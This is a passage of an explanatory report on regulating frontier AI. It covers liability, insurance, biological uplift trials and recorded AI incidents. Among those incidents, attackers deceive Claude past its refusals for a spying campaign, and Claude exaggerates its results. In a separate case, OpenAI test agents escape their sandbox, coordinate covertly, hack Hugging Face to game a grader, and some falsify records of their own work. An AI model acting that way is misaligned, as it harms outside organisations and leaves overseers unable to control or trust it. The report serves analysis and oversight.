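If a commercial model refuses to help a man with a grudge, he can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Bengio acknowledges that people can trick closed models too, but points out that attacks on open models are easier to find and that nobody can fix a copy once it has been released. Regulating the commercial developer therefore deprives the man only of whatever help the commercial model could give him beyond what the open one can.

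How much that difference matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Suppose they reach a new level of hacking skill six months after the best closed model. The safeguards then give the grid's owner six months to find and repair weaknesses, perhaps with the closed model's help. If the repairs take three months, the rule may prevent the blackout, but if they take two years, it mostly postpones the danger. The relevant lag is the one in the dangerous skill, and it may be shorter or longer than the lag in general test scores.

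A law could also cover developers of open-weight models before they publish them. Bengio thinks that publishing models may do more good than harm while they are too weak to cause a catastrophe, partly because academics can then study their safety. He wants elected governments, not chief executives, to decide when that is no longer true. He doubts that a majority of well-meaning people with powerful AI could defeat the few who misuse it, because an attacker could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, while the defenders were still looking for a cure.

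Foreign developers are harder to regulate. Some opponents in the West fear that caution at home would let China take the lead in a technology with military uses. Bengio calls this a tragic dilemma, but he notes that an AI system beyond human control would not stop at a border and that both sides can afford to invest in safety. A treaty would need a way to check compliance, which is difficult because software is easy to hide. He therefore suggests designing advanced chips to run only approved code, since very few companies make advanced chips. This would stop working if training became drastically cheaper.

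The objection that regulation gives foreign rivals a lead is serious where the cause is competitive pressure. In the two-team race, a moderate minimum safety standard applied only to the leader made a disaster more likely. The objection has little force where the cause is negligence, because quickly checking an internet connection gives a foreign rival no real lead.

### Rules that go out of date

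Several laws and bills identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this once looked sensible. Most progress came from pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Pretraining took so many chips and so much energy that regulators could track who was doing it, and its scale roughly predicted the model's abilities.

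A threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. It performs better when it uses more computing power to answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the smaller version, o1-mini, would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill, although it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

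Even counting the training operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. A model covered by the law might also produce a more efficient design, which the developer could use to build an equally capable model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the law covers the second model, and states might disagree.

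Bengio and colleagues propose requirements that take effect when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. This fits the danger better, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. Alternatively, a law could state general principles and let an agency fill in the details. Bengio's example is the US Federal Aviation Administration. An agency can correct its mistakes faster than a legislature can, but someone has to keep companies and politicians from misusing its discretion.

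Waiting for the technology to settle before regulating developers also has a downside. Bengio notes that laws, agencies and treaties take years to set up, and that nobody knows when much more dangerous systems will arrive.

### Companies that write their own rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. One worry is that large AI companies will use safety rules to keep out rivals. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 5% of the research budget of a company that spends $1 billion, but only 0.1% for one that spends $50 billion. The larger company might welcome such a rule even if the rule made nobody safer.

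Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI (2026), a US advocacy group that wants binding safety standards. The blueprints alone don't prove that regulatory capture is under way, because a company might publish one either to shut out small competitors or because it wants to slow down and fears that its rivals won't. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues shows how the second motive could make sense. Better evidence would be how much a proposed rule would cost a small company, and whether the rule exempts companies that can't build the most dangerous systems.

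Regulatory capture can also produce weak rules. Bengio argues that technology lobbyists have blocked or diluted legislation in many countries. If so, a government that does not regulate developers may already be doing what the largest companies want.

This problem is especially serious for a self-regulatory organization, in which an industry makes legally binding rules for its members. US securities brokers have one, and an article in Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering another for AI. Critics expect companies either to capture the organization or to be stifled by it. The article proposes designing it carefully, with a government agency supervising it and members able to appeal to that agency and then to a federal court. These checks would make capture harder, but they work only if the agency understands AI well enough to overrule the companies, which is the weakness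 the Cato article describes.

### Governments as a source of danger

Officials with the power to block dangerous models could also use that power for political reasons. A government that inspects every frontier developer might learn how to build better weapons or surveillance systems. Bengio, who supports regulation, also warns that governments could use advanced AI to oppress their own people, and that companies could use it to gain control of governments.

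ARI reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. Opponents of regulation can cite this as an example of the danger of giving officials discretion. But it also suggests that declining to pass a detailed law doesn't keep the government out of AI. Written criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would give a developer some way to challenge a refusal.

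Licensing and stop orders give officials a great deal of power that they could abuse, while a requirement to publish safety plans gives them little. Someone who fears governments more than companies could therefore accept required disclosure but reject licensing. Bengio would also put independent scientists and civil society representatives on developers' boards, so that neither the owners nor the government had sole control.

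Rules on private developers do not apply to a government that misuses its own system. Bengio and colleagues note that existing initiatives often leave out military AI.

### Whether safety measures only postpone the failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, make an argument against precautions while accepting how dangerous AI is. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Her friends should refuse, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will help her get high enough for it to kill her.

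The version about AI has four premises. A safety failure, defined as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome. Safety measures increase AI's expected power at the time of that first failure. Finally, people shouldn't do what they expect to make matters worse. It follows that they shouldn't take the safety measures.

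A hypothetical example shows how precautions could increase expected deaths by delaying an AI failure until it would do more harm. Suppose that without precautions, AI fails in two years and kills 10,000 people. With precautions, any failure would come after six years and kill 10 million. Even if the precautions had a 90% chance of preventing that later failure, the expected number of deaths would be 1 million. That chance would have to be 99.9% to bring expected deaths down to 10,000.

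Cappelen and colleagues doubt that precautions can be that good, because every precaution relies at some point on fallible people or equipment, and because destruction takes much less precision than protection. AI could help with defense, but if its ability to protect and its ability to destroy both kept growing, a brief imbalance between them could be disastrous. They think similar problems restrict efforts to limit the damage when precautions fail, though they concede that some measures can both help prevent disasters and limit their damage.

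The numbers above assume that the early failure prevents the later one. A fall ends a climb, but an accident that killed 10,000 people might not end AI development. If companies carried on, the failure in year six would happen anyway, and skipping the precautions would only add 10,000 deaths. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city. If nothing can save the town and the city, saving the village is clearly right, even though the first attack to succeed is then a larger one. They reply that nobody can be sure a final AI disaster is coming, and that an early one might make people more careful. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes their conclusion depend on how governments and companies would react to an accident.

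The argument also treats different measures alike. In an online discussion of *AI Safety*, one reader objected that the climber is a poor comparison for a pause in development, which the reader took to be safety advocates' main proposal. A pause would keep the climber at four feet instead of giving her chalk. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. Their argument is a stronger objection to modest minimum safety standards, which could prevent the small accidents, reassure investors and let the race continue.

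### Other ways to reduce the risk

**Rules on uses.** Instead of regulating developers, lawmakers could regulate what people do with AI, as the law against sabotage already does, but AI agents complicate this. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a user who gives an agent a legal goal, which the agent pursues by hiring people online for tasks that add up to a crime. It is possible that neither the user nor the workers intended a crime. Krook proposes offenses for users who knowingly get around an AI system's safeguards, and liability without proof of intent for risks that are common knowledge. He would also make developers liable for some public harms.

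Rules on how AI is used can also apply widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. A business that advertised a job on social media might have needed a plan, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. But the bill dealt with discrimination, and a rule limited to a few catastrophic uses could be much less burdensome.

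Under **strict liability**, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, as a tiger's owner does. Victims of the blackout would not have to prove what the engineer knew or should have checked. Weil would apply this rule to frontier AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that lawsuits should do more than mainly fill gaps until regulators take over, because liability directly addresses the harm that developers impose on others.

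Weil would use punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation, to deal with harm too large for any company to pay for. Courts would impose them in smaller cases that reveal a larger danger. Suppose a company's way of testing models has a 10% chance each year of causing a minor accident and a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm from the larger event is $10 billion a year, but a company worth $1 trillion would bear at most $1 billion of it. Courts could make the company bear the other $9 billion by adding $90 billion to the damages for each minor accident, an amount it could pay.

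However, nobody knows the true value of the 0.1% figure. The online discussion *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* acknowledges that a company might also learn to prevent the minor accidents without making the major one less likely. The accidents that would have warned everyone would then disappear. The suggested remedy is to base damages largely on how closely the two risks are correlated, which a court would also have to estimate. Weil himself, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), considers what other policies are needed where lawsuits fall short, and he also discusses compulsory insurance.

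Trout proposes compulsory insurance for developers, modeled on the rules for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic AI events, up to a limit set by law, and nobody else would be liable. Premiums are due before anything goes wrong, so they give managers a reason to be careful now. Trout thinks insurance would also counteract a selection effect, in which the most successful developers tend to be those that most underestimate the danger.

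Catastrophes are too rare for insurers to rely on past claims, so Trout expects them to study how disasters happen, inspect developers and lobby for stricter rules. A single pool of insurers covers US nuclear plants for harm to outsiders, and its engineers inspect the plants. The plants' owners also have a mutual insurer, which requires them to join an industry safety body. That body once got a company's top executives dismissed by sharing ignored warnings with the company's board and the government regulator.

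The cap weakens the proposal when developers are very rich. Trout wants it well above what a developer could pay, but also suggests that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would reduce activity without making developers more careful. For the company worth $1 trillion, a $200 billion cap would cut expected liability from $10 billion to $2 billion. The insurer would have no financial reason to worry about harm above the cap either. Trout doesn't present insurance as a replacement for regulation, and leaves the government to deal with losses that nobody can insure.

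Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover developers based on their size, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general AI. A company then couldn't avoid the law by keeping a model under a computing threshold. Regulators could also address dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a spy stealing a valuable algorithm or an employee sabotaging safety equipment. Since the duties wouldn't depend on a model's release, they could cover internal tests like those in the blackout stories.

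A spending threshold does not cover a developer that finds a cheap way to catch up, and it may not cover foreign developers at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan also do not specify what covered companies would have to do, so their proposal is compatible with anything from light disclosure to strict controls.

**Stronger defenses.** Society can also make attacks and accidents less damaging, for instance by repairing software and giving hospitals better backup power. These defenses work whether the attacker uses a closed, open-weight or foreign model. Bengio and colleagues assume that some people will misuse AI or use it recklessly, and they call for better tools to detect and resist attacks. But they expect AI eventually to get past human-built defenses. Defenders would then need powerful AI of their own, and would first have to make sure it was safe.

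The table applies these approaches to the blackout stories. The entries are interpretations, and the details of a law could change them.

| | The man with a grudge | The engineer who did not check | The managers who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on uses | Reach him directly, if police can find him | No effect unless testing counts as a use | No effect unless testing counts as a use |
| Strict liability and insurance | Give the developer a reason to refuse him | Reward better procedures and may bring inspections | Help if the cost of the risk exceeds the value of the lost week |
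| Rules on companies | Can require safeguards, but he may switch models | Can require a check before the test | Help most if the rival has to follow them too |
| Stronger defenses | Limit the damage, whichever model he uses | Limit the damage | Limit the damage but leave the race unchanged |

### Disputes about facts and about values

Researchers could measure some of what is in dispute in several of these disagreements. They can compare the dangerous capabilities of open-weight and closed models, and find out how long defenders take to fix a vulnerability, how much companies of different sizes spend on compliance, and whether insured developers have fewer accidents. Some of this evidence would come only after a law took effect, which is a reason to write laws that legislators can revise. The chance of an unprecedented catastrophe is also a question of fact, but nobody can measure it by counting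 past cases.

Better measurements would not settle every disagreement. Suppose everyone agreed that a model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and would otherwise cure a common cancer. A patient with that cancer might want the company to release the model, while a healthy parent might not. They would disagree about how much danger some people may impose on others in return for a benefit, not about the facts. Someone who fears a powerful state more than a powerful company need not be making a factual mistake either, although evidence about how each has behaved should influence that fear.

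The dispute over the burden of proof involves both kinds of disagreement. If developers must prove that a model is safe, mistakes will tend to delay or block useful models. If regulators must prove that a model is dangerous, mistakes will tend to let harmful models reach the public. Research can estimate how often each mistake would happen, but people still have to decide which one they would rather risk.

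## Controlled trials of how much AI helps an attacker

The danger from deliberate misuse depends on how many people want to cause mass harm, how capable they already are, and how much AI helps them. Trials can measure only the last of these, which is called uplift.

An example with invented numbers shows why the other two quantities still matter. Suppose 10,000 unskilled people try to start an epidemic, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and 20 trained biologists also try, each with a 1% chance. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 from the unskilled group and 0.2 from the biologists. If AI doubles the unskilled group's chances, it adds 0.01 to the total, but if it raises the biologists' chances by a tenth, to 1.1%, it adds 0.02. A small uplift for a few experts can therefore add more risk than a large one for thousands of novices. AI may also lead more people to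 try, which a trial with volunteers can't detect.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were beating most experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI. But it was unclear whether an untrained person could use a model to do the physical lab work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomized trial.

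Researchers assigned 77 novices to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. For eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them the goals but not the methods. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

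Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in growing human cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group.

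Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If their statistical model is right, AI probably helped a little, but it may have made no difference or even made success less likely.

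### What nine finishers can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so chance could easily have reversed the result. With two more completions, the AI group would have led six to five. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half.

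Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the much lower rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

The trial does rule out a huge effect on these tasks. If AI had made novices ten times as likely to finish, about 50 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of that group, or about 21 people, would finish.

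A real attack is harder than the trial's tasks, because the attacker also has to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together. Suppose AI raised a novice's chance of completing a whole attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A trial with 77 people in each group would very likely record no successes in either group, so researchers would miss the tenfold increase. They therefore have to test easier stages and guess how the results combine.

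### Clumsy hands or bad advice

One explanation for the low success rates is a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice. An experimenter has to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it, and Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes this as a skill that textbooks alone can't teach. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show technique.

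But the models also gave a lot of bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They studied a task whose first step, choosing materials, can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several options at once, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29, or 41%, completed the task. Some of the others might have failed at the laboratory bench anyway, so the hands-on success rate could be lower than 41%.

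Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Newer models might therefore help novices more than the trial suggests, but this is untested until someone repeats the laboratory work with them.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for this, since more than half of the novices without AI grew the cells. If the paper is right, the danger without AI is higher than many people assume. But AI may account for less of the total danger, because people can learn the basic skills without it.

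### Trials on paper

Novices seem to gain much more from AI when the task is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to weapons in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to a review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

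Hindustan Times reports that on one virology test, novices with AI scored 28% and leading experts scored 22%, but the latest models scored 55% to 61% with no human involved. Part of that gap may be because the models working alone were newer. It still shows why testing a model is different from a trial of a person. The test supplies a well-written question and needs only an answer, while an attacker has to know what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and then act on it. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. That finding covers writing the protocols, not carrying them out, and most of the novices in the laboratory trial didn't get from advice to a finished product.

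Planning is a step closer to an attack than answering questions. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people with little or no specialist training write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used an unreleased frontier model, and another used only the internet. A third group planned with the internet on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

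Uplift counted as material in the study only if the model improved a score by at least a tenth of its range, with statistical significance, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans passed. The test is strict, so there may still have been some uplift in the fields that failed it. In the chemical plans, for instance, the model helped with practical matters during revision but not with the science. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from having a second day.

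Several of the researchers work at Amazon. The developer used the findings to retrain the model and update its content filter, and when Gupta and colleagues repeated the test, the model no longer crossed the threshold. The second result is evidence that safeguards can reduce measured uplift, but nobody carried out any of the plans, and a determined attacker might work harder than a volunteer to get around the filter.

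Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial of an open-weight model. Ten novices wrote a plan using Beam, and ten others used Kimi K3, a rival model. The trial included no laboratory work and no group without AI. Reflection AI acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant. The company says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

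Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3 to estimate Beam's marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds to that of models already available. This comparison is reasonable because withholding Beam would not remove existing models. But small increases in risk can add up. If each of ten successive models improved an attacker's chances by 10% over the previous one, each release would look minor, but together they would multiply those chances by 2.6. Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, on which a score of 31% already exceeds the median expert's. Reflection AI still rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", partly because comparable open-weight models score almost as well.

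### How developers judge their own models

Trials with people were rare until recently. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with running one. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

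The system card for Claude Mythos 5, a safety report Anthropic published in June 2026, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

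Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed the lower threshold, though it says this is hard to judge with full confidence. That doesn't contradict the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues asked whether the evidence showed that older models helped, while Anthropic asked whether it could safely assume that a newer one did not, and with evidence this uncertain the answer to both questions can be no.

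Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 falls short of the higher threshold, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The strongest contrary evidence came from an exercise in protecting a crop from disease. Six biologists each worked with an AI expert and the model for 16 hours. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to show that specialist knowledge no longer matters, and because no team worked without the model, the time saved is only the graders' estimate.

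In a separate trial, teams planned catastrophic biological scenarios with the model's help, and experts found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic's trial on new chemical agents did have a comparison group, but it compared only three chemists using just the internet with seven using the model. These studies are small for a decision as important as whether to release the model, and the company making that decision profits from the release. A rule could require outside experts to repeat the studies with larger groups.

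Thresholds also depend on the model. In the same month, Anthropic judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up those who could.

### Hacking

There is much less evidence about human hackers. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) followed one student with no hacking experience who used AI agents in a security competition. The study can show how a novice works with such tools, but with one participant and no comparison group, it can't measure how much they help.

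We may learn more about hacking than about biology from testing models, because an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, while a biological attack usually needs someone in a laboratory. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on two tests of exploiting software flaws. It started strongly when the models had two hours but fell behind when they had six. A short test can therefore hide a difference that would matter to a patient attacker. Even a long test usually leaves out defenders who detect and respond to the attack. It also can't show whether someone with a grudge could use the model to attack a real power grid.

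### What safeguards could take away

Most of these results come from models without their normal safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety filters off, and Anthropic ran its uplift trials on a version it had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Such tests approximate what someone would gain by stealing a model, or by downloading an open-weight one and removing its safeguards. The help measured in these tests is also the most that safeguards could remove.

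If AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed, perfect safeguards on every model would cut the novice's chances by 30%. If the true figure is 2.62, the top of the credible interval, the cut would be 62%. But if the novice could switch to an open-weight model that still made success 1.2 times as likely, perfect safeguards on only the closed models would cut the novice's chances by only about 15%, using the 1.42 estimate.

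Nearly 90% of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they had no difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed, despite the models' safety filters. A law requiring developers to have a filter would therefore achieve little unless someone also tested whether the filter worked.

Access limits may matter more for people with scientific training, whose chances of success are higher to begin with. Anthropic sells a version of Mythos 5, called Claude Fable 5, that passes requests for advanced biology research to a less capable model. Only vetted users can get the full biological capabilities. This restriction could deny an unvetted biologist the help that matters most. It wouldn't stop a vetted scientist who later decided to do harm, and it inconveniences honest researchers waiting for approval.

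Filters and vetting wouldn't stop a government that stole the model. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected biological capabilities of Mythos 5, though it doesn't believe such states are currently making this a priority. A rule against this danger would have to set security standards for the developer's computers.

RAND recommends combining access limits with other protections, including screening weapon ingredients and detecting misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* reports that the US government has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. These rules add a check between planning an attack and starting laboratory work.

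Laboratories may need rules too. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments. People still had to build it, prepare materials and fix some equipment failures, and its creators didn't measure how much it would help a novice. But if such laboratories take orders from outsiders, a customer could avoid the hands-on difficulties that stopped most of the 153 novices. The laboratory's operator would then be better placed than the AI developer to check what the customer was making.

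## Recorded attacks with AI and accidents at AI developers

Beyond controlled trials with volunteers, there are reports of what attackers and companies have done with AI in real events, usually written by the company whose model was involved. These events include a large malicious hacking campaign and a series of accidents in which models under test broke into real computers. No published account describes a death, or damage close to the billions of dollars that would make an event a catastrophe.

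### Spies using a commercial model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

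People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as whether to move from scouting a network to attacking it and which data to steal. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

That percentage is a share of the labor, not a measure of uplift. If the campaign would otherwise have needed ten hackers, one or two could now run it. The group would do more harm if it used the spare hackers to attack more targets, but not if it attacked the same targets with a smaller staff. No comparison campaign exists to show which happened. The group was well funded and relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download, so it might have broken into the same places without AI. Claude also exaggerated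 its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting logins that didn't work, so people had to check its claims.

Several outside security researchers doubted the 80–90% figure when Anthropic published it. The report names no victims and includes no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own records, so the figure rests on Anthropic's reading of its own logs. Anthropic had a reason to overstate the figure, because a powerful model attracts customers, and a reason to understate it, because spies' use of its model is embarrassing.

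The hackers had to deceive Claude into helping because Anthropic had trained it to refuse such work. The attack's persistence eventually led Anthropic to detect it. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts and warned the victims and the authorities. According to its announcement, it told the public on November 13, about two months after it first noticed the activity. Anthropic was well placed to catch the attackers because they were using its servers. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have been monitoring them.

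The campaign was a serious crime but far from a catastrophe. Anthropic reports that the group stole data and gained lasting access to networks, and it describes no destruction. Such access could be a first step toward sabotage, but nothing in the report indicates that the group planned any.

### An insider at xAI

A deliberate act can also come from inside a developer. In May 2025, someone made an unauthorized change to the instructions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process and violated its policies. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten the review and have staff monitor the chatbot around the clock.

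The harm was even further from catastrophe than in the spying case, because the strange replies were public and xAI could reverse the change quickly. It is more worrying that one person was able to alter a product with millions of users without a colleague's approval. If someone used the same kind of access to weaken a filter against advice on weapons, users might not notice. A system that blocks every change until a second person approves it is an ordinary precaution, and it would probably have prevented the incident.

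### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The best-documented accident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on it, and Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own side. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices to examine the models' behavior and wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

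OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, programs that work through many steps without a person directing each one. It switched off the filters that protect its public products because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents were not supposed to have access to the internet or to each other, but they found ways to reach both through an internal store of software packages that they all shared.

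The first signs appeared in May, during training, when one agent left a note in the store asking for a file it needed. Other agents began to answer such notes and add their own. By May 26, agents had reached the internet. There they found access codes that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used the codes to create files on the site. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board.

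On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, though agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before.

The agents then used the store so heavily that it failed on July 4. Staff discovered the takeover the next day, took the store offline and rebuilt it without the flaw the agents had used. They restarted the hacking tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, although other staff had identified it on June 27.

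Within about a day of the restart, agents were on the internet again and had set up a new message board. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers. The agents took control of some of the company's main systems and copied private code. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to hacking tests.

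Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on July 20, after an alert about other agents breaking into its internal systems. It told the public on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI disclosed the incident one day after it understood what had happened, but it took much longer to disclose the earlier warnings. It first described the message boards publicly on August 5, at a security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That was ten weeks after agents had first written to Hugging Face through other people's accounts.

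### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the weakness the agent must use. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more time were also more likely to use the board.

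The accounts differ about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked. The agents could already generate correct answers without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check how they had produced them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks days earlier without attacking the company.

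Each agent had instructions to use only one specified weakness. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. An excerpt in an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* describes an agent that refused and called the activity malicious.

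The agents may not have wanted to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. This is compatible with the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues read, because an agent can knowingly break into a system to look for particular information and leave everything else alone.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' collection showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic grader, not people, but the records would still have misled anyone who relied on them.

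OpenAI traced part of this behavior to training. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. When a training task was faulty or very hard, an agent sometimes got the right result by breaking into parts of the system it was not supposed to touch. Training rewarded the result, so it also reinforced the break-in. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

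### Other tests that reached real systems

Other developers have had similar accidents. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have found that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models broke into three real organizations during tests with faulty settings, which dated back to April. One model, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed these cases on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's first announcement, and later temporarily halted outside hacking tests of its models.

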